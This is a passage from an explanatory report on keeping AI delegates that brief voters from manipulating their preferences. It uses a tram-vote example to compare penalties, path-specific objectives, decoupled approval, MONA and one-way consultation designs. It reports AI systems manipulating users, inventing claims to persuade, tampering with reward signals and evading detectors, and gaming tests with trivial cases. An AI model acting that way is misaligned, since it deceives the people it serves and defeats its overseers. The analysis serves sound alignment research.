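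This limit holds only if the developer penalises a shift as often as the delegate is rewarded for it. Suppose voters' new opinion of trams lasts for ten votes and raises contentment by the same amount in each. If the developer penalises the shift only once, all the thresholds rise tenfold. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, on which Carroll was the lead author, gives an example of the same problem, in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at the first step because Bob objects, but once converted he gives it 100 points at every later step, so any system that plans more than two steps ahead converts him. The 2022 objective avoids this particular problem because it adds up the distance at every step.

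A serious drawback of a heavy penalty is that it would teach the delegate to omit the facts most likely to change a voter's mind, which are often the ones the voter most needs. Suppose voters overestimate the price of the line, and a briefing with the correct figure raises support by six points. That briefing receives the same penalty as the slanted one. At a weight of 1.2, it scores 46.8, while a briefing that leaves the mistake uncorrected scores 52.

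A developer can cap shifts instead of penalising them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in total and in any one step. With a two-point limit, neither six-point briefing would be allowed, however much contentment it produced. But shifts below the limit carry no penalty, so a model rewarded for contentment would use the full two points, which is enough to produce a tie in a city where 48% support the line.

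Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal. Their formula also compares expected preferences with and without the system, so if the city applied it to average opinion, opposite shifts would cancel out and use none of the budget.

### The baseline carries the value judgement

A penalty needs a baseline for measuring the shift. Suppose support for the tram line is 54% after the delegate's briefing. It was 45% when voters signed up for their delegates, and would be 48% today without any briefing. Support would be 44% if voters had instead read a random selection of articles about the line, most of which are by opponents, and 53% if they had read an official leaflet with the correct cost.

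| Baseline | Support | Shift the developer charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Views when voters signed up | 45% | 9 points |
| Views today without a briefing | 48% | 6 points |
| Views after a random selection of articles | 44% | 10 points |
| Views after the official leaflet | 53% | 1 point |

The briefing is the same in every row of the table. Using the views people held when they signed up treats every later change of mind as suspect. Random articles are neutral only if the pool they are drawn from is neutral. Carroll and colleagues could arrange this in their simulation by spreading the content evenly around the circle, but a city has only what its newspapers and campaigners produce. The leaflet avoids penalising accurate information, provided voters can trust whoever writes it.

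Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor, since a tutor who changes nothing is useless. They also warn that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing views are harmful, such as discriminatory ones. If a false rumour about immigrants is driving opposition to a housing project, that baseline penalises a delegate for every mind it changes by correcting the rumour.

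They also propose a separate rule that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, but may help reduce them. A developer could use this rule to exempt from the penalty any shift caused by telling citizens the tram's correct cost. The rule would be less useful for a forecast of passenger numbers when experts disagree about what counts as an error.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a formal model to show why mathematics can't settle the choice. The standard model of an AI system's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores the results. The paper's "dynamic-reward" version adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers everything that affects how they judge the outcome, including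 beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

*T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*

so an action *a* can change both the world, from *s* to *s′*, and the person, from *θ* to *θ′*. Each *θ* has its own reward function. In the tram city, *s* includes whether the line exists, *θ* is what a voter thinks of it, and *a* is the choice of briefing.

If one way of acting is best according to every *θ* the person could reach, the system should choose it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous". Bob's case is ambiguous because he would never want to see conspiracy theories as he is now, but would always want to see them once converted. Readers will probably side with the original Bob. But the same model, with the same numbers, could describe a pupil who hates mathematics until a persistent tutor gets her to love it, and many people would side with her later self. The reason for preferring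 one self therefore has to come from outside the model.

The paper then compares eight ways to define what an aligned system should maximise.

| Standard for judging the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's views at each moment | Rewards moving people to views that are easier to satisfy |
| The person's final views | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| The person's initial views | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
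| The views they would have had without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving those views |
| Current views, but only if they develop as they would have without the system | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| Current views, looking only one step ahead | Permits influence that works in one step, and limits what the system can do |
| One privileged set of views | Someone has to choose it, and influence can still pay |
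| At least as good as doing nothing, according to every view the person could reach | Doing nothing may be all that qualifies |

All eight standards either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The 2022 objective is a weighted mixture of the standards based on current views, initial views and views without the system, so it relies less on any one of them but still has the weaknesses of all three.

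The last standard in the table would rule out even a good tram briefing, although it sounds the most reasonable. If the correct cost figure tips the vote, the line gets built, and a voter who still opposed it would consider that worse than no briefing. Kanwal and Tran object that the standard would often recommend inaction in practice. The 2024 paper anticipates this objection and says that if no action is acceptable to all of a person's possible selves, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That question is fair for briefings but harder to apply to the delegate's vote, because abstaining also affects the result.

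### Paying the delegate to hold views still

Some baselines create a new incentive to influence. Suppose a developer charges for any departure from the views people signed up with. If outside drift has moved support by *d* points and the delegate moves it by *s*, the penalty is

*λ × |d + s|*

The penalty is smallest when *s = −d*. If rising petrol prices add six points to support for the tram, the delegate can avoid the whole penalty by persuading voters against the tram until support falls by six points. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimising blindly for closeness to initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. They include the natural baseline partly to offset this.

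If the baseline follows outside drift correctly, the penalty becomes *λ × |s|* and the delegate does best by not shifting views. But a predicted baseline can miss the drift. Suppose the shift model was trained before petrol prices rose, so it still predicts 48% support when voters without a briefing would now be at 54%. The developer would penalise the delegate for a six-point shift it didn't cause, and the delegate could again reduce the penalty by persuading people back towards 48%. The same error can occur with an individual voter. If she changes her mind about the tram after looking after a disabled relative, and the model has no data about the relative, the developer will wrongly attribute her new view to the delegate.

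An unexposed group would catch the effect of petrol prices, because its members pay them too, but it can't help with the individual voter.

### When the shift model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues also tested how well their learned networks measured the shifts. The networks ranked the recommenders correctly, giving the penalised one a higher summed score than the unpenalised one, as the true preferences did. The networks' estimates of the size of the shifts were much less reliable. In the most important case, the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, they put the distance from natural preferences at 3.53, less than half the true distance of 8.58.

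A model that missed as much would score the slanted tram briefing's six-point shift as about 2.5 points. The penalty weight needed to make the slanted briefing lose to the neutral one would rise from 0.33 to about 0.8, and the weight needed against the anti-tram briefing from 1 to about 2.4. A developer who didn't know about the error would set the penalty too low.

Random error causes a different problem, because a penalty on the size of a shift applies to errors in both directions. If the city measures a harmless briefing's effect with 1,000 unexposed voters, chance alone will produce an apparent shift of about 1.3 points on average. This narrows the gap between harmless and slanted briefings and raises the first threshold from 0.33 to about 0.42.

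Training makes these errors worse by selecting for them. Suppose a developer has a shift model whose estimates are typically within two points of the truth, and the delegate tries 1,000 different briefings that would each shift opinion by six points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest estimate will be about 6.5 points too low, so a briefing that moves voters six points will appear to have no effect. This can happen even if the delegate doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training keeps whatever scores best.

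The 2022 simulation showed no sign of this. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender entirely on the networks' simulated users, its true summed score was 15.52, slightly better than the networks' estimate of 15.15. But the recommender could choose among only six types of selection, which left few gaps to exploit, whereas a delegate can write any text. The networks had also learned from histories of largely random recommendations, which were close to the baseline they had to predict, and an operator who has always briefed everyone has no such records.

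The obvious precaution is to check the shift model regularly against real unexposed groups, especially on the briefings it rates as harmless. The developer also has to retrain it as the delegate changes, because a model fitted to last year's briefings may not detect the tricks used in this year's.

### Penalising the method of persuasion

No one seems to have published a test of an induced-shift penalty on a language model that advises real people. The closest experiment with language models penalises how a model persuades instead of how much it changes anyone's views. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Another language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor had three turns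 to present a fixed set of evidence, and its reward was the change in the juror's belief.

With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the smaller prosecutor's average effect from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, though nobody had told the models to lie. Misrepresenting evidence, pressuring the juror and inventing facts were among the tactics most closely associated with large shifts, but so was logical argument. A penalty on the shift itself would have discouraged all four tactics.

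Wei and colleagues instead penalised the prosecutor by 0.3 for each of 11 kinds of illegitimate tactic that an auditing model found in its arguments. The number of tactics per case fell by 55–57%. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but only by 26–27%, compared with about 75% for the smaller model when it trained without a penalty. When the models first learned from a stronger model's examples of honest persuasion, tactics fell by 60–72% and persuasiveness rose by 31–49%. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them nearly perfect at it but barely changed their use of illegitimate tactics.

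This approach is attractive for a delegate because it doesn't penalise accurate information. In the tram city, the delegate would be penalised if its briefing changed minds with an invented price, but not if it did so with the correct one. But the penalty reduced threats and other kinds of pressure more than it reduced distortion, which is the greater danger in a written briefing. The same language model also played the juror and the auditor, so the results may overstate how well the method works if the model is swayed as juror by distortions it misses as auditor.

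An auditor that looks for illegitimate tactics would also have approved GPT-4o's historical summaries, which shifted readers' opinions using accurate facts. A slanted choice of facts is detectable mainly by its effect on readers, so a developer who penalises tactics still needs to measure how much opinions shift.

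## Rewarding the delegate as if it had changed nobody's preferences

If the developer penalizes the delegate for shifting citizens' preferences, the delegate still gains reward from its influence, so the penalty has to be the right size to offset that gain. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the gain, using what they call a path-specific objective. For each message, the developer calculates the reward the delegate would have received if citizens' views had developed as they would under some default behaviour, and gives it that reward. Citizens may still change their minds, but their new views don't affect the reward.

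This means the developer doesn't have to decide which political views are desirable. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be unethical to build a ranking of political views into a system at all. It also avoids penalizing the delegate for correcting a voter's mistake. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They consider the former often preferable, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change minds.

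### Cutting the arrows that run through views

The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. A square marks the system's decision, a diamond marks its reward, and the other points stand for everything else that matters. The diagram for the tram vote has five arrows connecting four points: the briefing (the decision), voters' views, the result of the vote, and contentment (the reward).

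- Briefing → views
- Views → result
- Views → contentment
- Result → contentment
- Briefing → contentment, because people like a briefing that is easy to read

An *instrumental control incentive* is the formal version of an incentive to influence. A system has a control incentive over a quantity *X* if the expected reward from its best decision, *a\**, would change if *X* took the value it would have under a different decision *a*, while everything else still followed from *a\**. For example, a model might be able to send either the neutral briefing or the one slanted in favour of the line. The slanted briefing earns more, 54. If the model sent it but citizens held the views that the neutral briefing would have left them with, the line would lose and the reward would fall to 52. The model therefore has a control incentive over citizens' views.

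Such an incentive is a property of the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which is about why an agent chose its behaviour. A model can have the incentive without having learned to act on it.

To remove the incentive, the developer deletes the arrow from the briefing to views. Over several votes, the briefing can also change views indirectly. It decides one vote, the city builds the tram line, and riding the tram changes people's opinions before the next vote. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also delete the arrows to later views from the rest of the world, which the system may have altered. These deletions apply only when the reward is calculated, so the real briefing still affects its readers as before.

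If *U* is the reward, *a* the delegate's action and *Z* the views, ordinary training maximises

*𝔼(U(a, Z_a))*

where *Z_a* are the views that follow from the action. The path-specific objective replaces them with the views that would have followed from a default action *ā*:

*𝔼(U(a, Z_ā))*

The full definition subtracts what the default action would have earned, but that amount is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which one is best.

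### The tram vote under the new reward

A developer could apply the idea by letting the vote take place and counting how many people's baseline views the result satisfies. After the slanted briefing, the city builds a line that only 48% would have wanted, so the briefing scores 48. After the neutral one, the city rejects the line and the briefing scores 52, so the delegate no longer earns a higher score by slanting the briefing.

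With this shortcut, the briefing can still affect the result by changing voters' views, which is safe only while the baseline is accurate. Suppose 52% supported the line when voters signed up, support has since fallen to 48%, and the developer still uses the sign-up views. The neutral briefing leads to a rejection and scores 48, while the slanted one gets the line built and scores 52, so the delegate gains four points by campaigning to restore the old majority. The full objective prevents this by calculating the result, as well as the score, from the default views. In that calculation the line wins whichever briefing the delegate sends, so both score 52.

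The table compares the rewards when the baseline is correct, at 48% support.

| Briefing | Ordinary reward | Shortcut | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Slanted for the line | 54 | 48 | 52 |
| Slanted against the line | 58 | 52 | 52 |
| Slanted for the line, plus 5 points for being easy to read | 59 | 53 | 57 |

In the last row, the shift in opinion returns as a side effect. The model isn't rewarded for changing minds, but it sends the slanted briefing because people find it easier to read, and the city builds the line. This takes a bonus of more than four points under the shortcut, but under the full objective any bonus is enough, regardless of the size of the shift. Even a briefing that moved opinion by 30 points would then beat the neutral one if it were slightly easier to read. A slanted briefing could plausibly be easier to read, since one-sided text can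 leave out the qualifications that make a balanced account difficult.

The full objective doesn't reward or penalize good information either. A briefing that corrects voters' overestimate of the cost also scores 52. The delegate might leave the correction out under a heavy penalty, but here it has no reason to omit or include it, so the developer has to reward accuracy separately.

### Three ways to estimate the default views

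Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the substituted views.

| Method | Views used in the reward | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would develop if a trusted policy chose the messages, such as sending everyone an official leaflet | A simulation of how citizens respond to messages |
| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how views usually change, such as one point a month towards the line | Knowledge of the natural trend |
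| Fixed state | Those recorded at the start | A record, and little change since |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as approximations. The fixed state corresponds to training the delegate against a frozen preference model.

Whichever method the developer uses, the estimate must not depend on the delegate's own action, even indirectly. Spillover can break this rule. Suppose the developer takes the default views from an unexposed group. The briefing slanted against the line lowers support to 42% among readers, and their conversations lower it to 45% in the unexposed group. The developer then counts 55% as content with a rejection. The slanted briefing scores 55 against 52 for the neutral one, so the delegate again has an incentive to slant the briefing.

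An outdated baseline does less damage here than under a penalty, where the delegate can earn reward by pushing voters back towards their old views. Under the full objective, the outdated views give every briefing the same score, so the delegate gains nothing by pushing. The error still affects how the delegate votes, because a delegate whose reward depends on a voter's old opinion will learn to vote against a line that she now wants.

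### The path-specific objective in simulations

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the path-specific objective in a small puzzle. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

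That flexibility has a drawback. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. A delegate that recorded citizens' views again before each decision could similarly treat last month's accidental shift in those views as this month's starting point.

The larger test used a simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Small neural networks learned to predict what users would click, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This rewarded networks whose users had become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection, calculating it as if users had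 their default preferences.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. In this simulation, even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, whatever the incentive, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

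The result is good evidence that the calculation does what the diagram predicts. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for a delegate, because the researchers could read every user's preferences directly from the simulation, which nobody can do with voters.

### Whether political views are stable enough

Removing a system's incentive to influence something makes the system safe only if that thing is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this way, but they also say that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove, though a single example can show that something is unstable.

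The slant in the GPT-4o summaries that Shu and colleagues tested comes close to such an example. How much this matters depends on timing. Much larger shifts faded in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which suggests that people's views recover. But a briefing arrives in the days before a vote, so they may not recover in time. Long-held party loyalties may meet the stability condition, but opinions about a new tram line in the week of the vote probably don't.

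Side effects are also unlikely to be random. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender rewarded only for interest will keep choosing that content, and the harm will build up in one direction. The easy-to-read tram briefing is a milder case. To guard against this, a developer would have to supplement the objective by measuring actual shifts in preferences or penalising them.

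### Why the reward is hard to calculate

With a single message and an immediate reward, a comparison with people who received the default message is enough, in principle, to estimate the path-specific objective. Over several steps, the objective requires quantities that no experiment can fully supply. Suppose the briefing decides the vote and the city builds the tram line. To score the briefing, the developer needs to know how content people would be in a city that has the tram, judged by the views they would hold next year if the briefing had never affected events. No citizen can live with the tram and also have the opinions of someone who has never seen it built. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation or extra assumptions about how causes combine can supply the missing numbers, but the reward is then only as accurate as the simulation or the assumptions.

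The developer therefore needs a model of citizens, much as with a penalty. Someone also has to decide how to divide a person's mind into points on a diagram, and which to protect. For the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service. For a delegate, the equivalent would be citizens' trust. A delegate rewarded for winning trust may give good service, but its later briefings will also be more persuasive.

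Neither the ice-cream puzzle nor the recommender involved a language model, and it is unclear whether any developer has trained a deployed language model with a path-specific objective. Several related methods are easier to apply because they don't require modeling people's views.

### Context swapping and decoupled approval

Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied incentives that a training method hides without removing. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting users better or by making them easier to predict. A system that learns only from its immediate reward normally doesn't learn to do the second, because the benefit comes later. They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Simple short-sighted learners almost never cooperated, as intended. When the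 researchers added selection among a population of learners, many cooperated, although the reward hadn't changed.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. In the tram city, a delegate that briefed one ward in March would move to another in April, and a rival would benefit from any change the first delegate had caused. Swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of the simple learners, though in some settings cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that test, swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

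Context swapping is a poor fit for personal delegates in any case. A delegate that keeps moving can't get to know a citizen, and if one model runs all the delegates, the rival that benefits is the same model.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an assistant that asks its user for satisfaction ratings and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. They propose drawing two actions independently from the assistant's current behaviour. The assistant carries out one, the user rates the other, and training uses only the rating. If the action carried out makes the user rate everything more generously, the extra points go to whichever action the user is rating, so they don't reinforce the one that caused them.

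The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. Its ratings were stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Two versions of decoupled approval reduced this to 6% and 12%, and an agent whose training signal couldn't be tampered with also disturbed the blocks in 6%. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector to ordinary training failed because the agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

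The mathematical guarantee depends on tampering raising all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. It is a poor fit for political persuasion, which makes people like one side's arguments more. Suppose citizens who haven't read a slanted briefing would rate the neutral one 52 and the slanted one 48, but those who have just read a slanted briefing rate another like it 60, and still give the neutral one 52. If the model sends slanted briefings to a share *p* of citizens, slanted drafts receive an average of

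*48 + 12p*

which exceeds 52 once *p* is more than a third. Below that share, training moves the model towards neutral briefings. Above it, training makes the slant more common, and that in turn raises its ratings further.

### Short-horizon training with outside approval

A newer method does have results with language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, want to stop a system from using one step to set up a better score in a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and everything expected to follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it with only two things:

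*immediate reward + approval*

The approval comes from an overseer who judges how useful the action will be in future, without seeing its results. The system can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In the diagram, the system still has a control incentive over the current situation, reward and approval, but not over later ones.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. MONA used the same rewards and differed only in not passing credit back from the second step to the first. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that measured whether the code worked.

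A delegate could cheat in the same way, by using a briefing to make a citizen's later opinion easier to draft. With MONA, an independent reviewer would score the briefing, and the citizen's later ratings of the draft would never count towards that score. This method needs no estimate of the citizen's baseline views.

The protection covers only influence that is rewarded in a later step. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that MONA can't prevent a chatbot from winning a good rating by agreeing with the user in a single reply, and that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. If the citizen rates the briefing right after reading it, a persuasive briefing may earn a higher reward immediately. So someone else has to review it, but a skilful briefing may mislead that reviewer too.

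The basis for the reviewer's approval also matters. In another experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the task, and the cheating returned. Predictions can also mislead reviewers. The researchers give the example of an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders may notice a trick that will earn a high reward and bet on it without mentioning that it is a trick. Similarly, reviewers who approve briefings because they expect citizens to be content afterwards would approve the slanted tram briefing, so they have to judge the text itself.

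Farquhar and colleagues (2025) didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because it prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand and they thought closer monitoring would be enough. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. A model that briefs a whole electorate seems a reasonable candidate for MONA, especially since losing briefings whose merits no reviewer can see would matter little.

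Human reviewers can't read every briefing a model tries out in training, so a developer would probably train another model to imitate them. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this kind of learned approval in a small grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. With the best learned approval, it never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9%. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of cheating therefore isn't very reassuring, because an agent that had barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

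## Consultation in which information flows only one way

With every training method so far, one system both briefs people and learns from those same people. An operator can also separate the two tasks by letting information flow in only one direction.

*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) lists more than 100 ways of involving the public in policy, from opinion polls to citizens' juries. It distinguishes three kinds of engagement by how information flows between the public and the sponsor, the body that commissions the exercise.

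- Public communication: information goes from the sponsor to the public. The sponsor doesn't ask for feedback and has no plan for using it.
- Public consultation: information goes from the public to the sponsor, with no formal dialogue. The sponsor takes the answers to be opinions people already hold.
- Public participation: information goes both ways, and the dialogue changes opinions on both sides.

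A delegate that briefs citizens before asking for their views belongs under participation, even if it never discusses anything with them. Rowe and Frewer count cases as participation even when the public only receives extra information from the sponsor before responding. They argue that each kind of engagement needs its own standard of success. A change of opinion is one aim of participation, but in a consultation it means the sponsor no longer learns what people thought beforehand.

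### Three designs and their leaks

In the tram city, a listen-only delegate would interview each voter and cast a vote, but never brief anyone. A blind adviser would brief voters without receiving any data on their views, and voters would cast their own votes. A split system would use an adviser to brief voters and a separate recorder to listen to them and vote, each with its own operator, data and training reward.

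| Design | What crosses the boundary | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Listen-only delegate | Questions to voters, answers back | Choice of questions, confirmation messages, published results |
| Blind adviser | Briefings to voters | Clicks, follow-up questions, ratings, published results |
| Split system | Briefings from the adviser, answers to the recorder | Influence that voters carry from one to the other, a shared base model, a common owner, published results |

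A listen-only delegate still has to ask questions, and a question can contain an argument. In a sample interview from Anthis and colleagues, a simulated citizen wanted strict controls on the use of AI in biology. The agent asked how to prevent the record-keeping from slowing down urgent medical research. The follow-up was reasonable, but it also raised the main objection to the citizen's position. A fixed questionnaire would prevent this, but it would also remove the follow-ups that make an interview informative.

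Confirmation messages can also pass information back to the voter. If the delegate ends with "You oppose the line because it costs too much", a voter who mentioned the cost only in passing reads a tidier opinion than the one she gave. Ending with "Your answers are saved" avoids this but leaves any misunderstanding uncorrected.

A blind adviser can learn about voters from what they click on and what they ask. To prevent this, the operator could send every briefing to everyone and let software on each voter's own device pick out the relevant parts, such as those for shopkeepers on the tram route. Public results are harder to keep from the adviser, and an operator who sent each ward a different briefing could compare the ward results to learn which slant worked, without questioning any voters. If the whole city gets the same briefing, the operator has only one result per vote and can infer little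 about the briefing's effect. But a blind adviser can't detect its own accidental slant, so someone else has to measure it.

In a split system, the adviser briefs the same voters whose views the recorder collects. Separation removes the adviser's reward for shifting those views, but the recorder still has to question voters before the briefing goes out, or it will record the shifted views.

If the adviser and the recorder share a base model, the recorder can add a second error in the same direction as the adviser's. Suppose the adviser's uneven choice of facts raises support from 48% to 50.5%. One voter in ten gives the recorder an unclear answer, and the recorder, which has the same leaning, wrongly marks a fifth of these voters as supporters. This raises recorded support by another two points, to 52.5%. Using models from different companies helps only if their leanings differ.

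A company that owns both systems can undo the separation without changing either system's reward. It could combine their logs, or keep whichever pair of versions retains the most customers. Voters may also doubt the company's promises. Only 15% of Americans in a survey published by Anthropic said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

### Listen-only AI in government and research

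The UK government already uses AI to analyse written responses to public consultations. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which finds common themes in the answers to each question. Officials edit and approve the list of themes. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme appears. The model sends nothing to respondents, though they have usually read the government's description of its proposal.

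Evaluations of Consult use the F1 score, which measures how well two sets of themes match:

*F1 = 2 × shared themes / (2 × shared themes + wrongly added themes + missed themes)*

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and a human reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The table shows average scores from three live consultations.

| Consultation | Size | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers with each other |
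|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | About 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation, England and Wales | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits | 87,738 answers checked | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish figures come from *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), and the figures on benefits come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, which reports that Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

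The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult sorts answers at least as well as a human process. Its comparison favours Consult, however, because the 125 reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. When two people edit the same draft independently, each version tends to stay closer to the draft than to the other version, even if the draft is mediocre. The two scores being compared also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. The UK government says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison also favours Consult, because it is easier to match either of two groups than to match one in particular.

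Consult is better suited to counting opinions than to representing individuals. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers changed the themes for 40% of responses, but this moved each theme by only about one place in the rankings on average. On one question, the changes reversed the order of Consult's two most common themes, from 318 and 277 answers to 250 and 329. A delegate has less room for error, because a mistake about one voter still matters when an opposite mistake about another balances the total.

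One-way input also gives people no chance to object when the system misses their point. Makinson and colleagues report that reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of the Scottish responses, often because the list lacked a suitable theme. Consult used that label 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In the benefits consultation, where reviewers judged only 4.5% of answers to fall outside the listed themes, Consult's performance didn't differ between people with and without a disability. Officials caught these omissions because they read the responses. In an earlier press release, the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, though they would still review the themes and how Consult sorted responses into them.

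AI interviewers collect more detail than a consultation form. Anthropic has built one in which Claude drafts an interview guide for researchers to revise, conducts the interviews, and looks for themes in the answers, which researchers then check. After a first test with 1,250 professionals, the company used it to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents the results.

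The project shows that collecting views from tens of thousands of people is feasible, but outside the interviews, information flows both ways. The participants were Claude users, so Claude had talked to them before it asked for their views. Anthropic also says the findings help shape how it builds Claude, which will talk to many of the same people again.

### A delegate that can send only approved messages

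Even a listen-only delegate has to tell citizens when a vote is coming. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a way to limit such messages in their second oracle design, the low-bandwidth oracle. It chooses each answer from a list that people have checked in advance. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The oracle's reward depends only on its next answer, so it has no reason to spread a harmful plan over several individually harmless answers.

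A delegate's list might contain four messages:

- A vote on this proposal opens on Monday.
- Please answer the questions about this proposal.
- Your answers are saved.
- There is not enough information to vote for you.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This makes some sense for their purpose of stopping a highly capable system from talking people into releasing it. It works badly in politics, where "Your neighbours support this" is short enough to pass almost any limit. People have to approve the content of each message as well as its length.

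Several narrow channels can together carry as much information as a wide one. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the oracles could instead supply the two halves of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend scoring each answer before asking the next question. An operator would have to apply the same rule to all of a delegate's messages, including those that reach the same household through different family members.

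The delegate can also do harm by choosing who receives an approved message. Suppose it votes only for people who answer its questions, and 80% answer with a reminder but only 60% without one. If it reminds only the 48,000 supporters of the tram line, it casts 38,400 votes for the line and 31,200 against. The line wins with 55%, although nobody has changed their mind. The operator therefore has to fix who receives a message and when, as well as its wording.

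Some messages make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. If *L* is the list, *R* the reward, *o* the message sent and ∅ a blank message, the condition is

*argmax 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o′))*

where both sides pick the best answer *o′* from *L*. The left side assumes that the oracle stays silent, and the right side that people hear its answer. A forecast of the tram vote could fail this test: if the delegate stays silent, only "likely to lose" is correct, but announcing "likely to win" might make that correct instead. Such forecasts therefore don't belong on the list.

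### Who informs citizens instead

If the delegate can't brief voters, voters need another source of information. An official voter guide is the obvious candidate, but it can be wrong even though it is independent of the delegate. Swiss voters receive a government booklet before each federal vote. In 2019, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court annulled a 2016 vote in which a proposal on the taxation of married couples had narrowly lost. It did so because the government had told voters that about 80,000 dual-earner couples paid more tax than they would if unmarried, when the true number was about 454,000. Because everyone had received the same figure, critics could find the error and challenge it in court. That would be much harder if 100,000 delegates had each written their own briefing.

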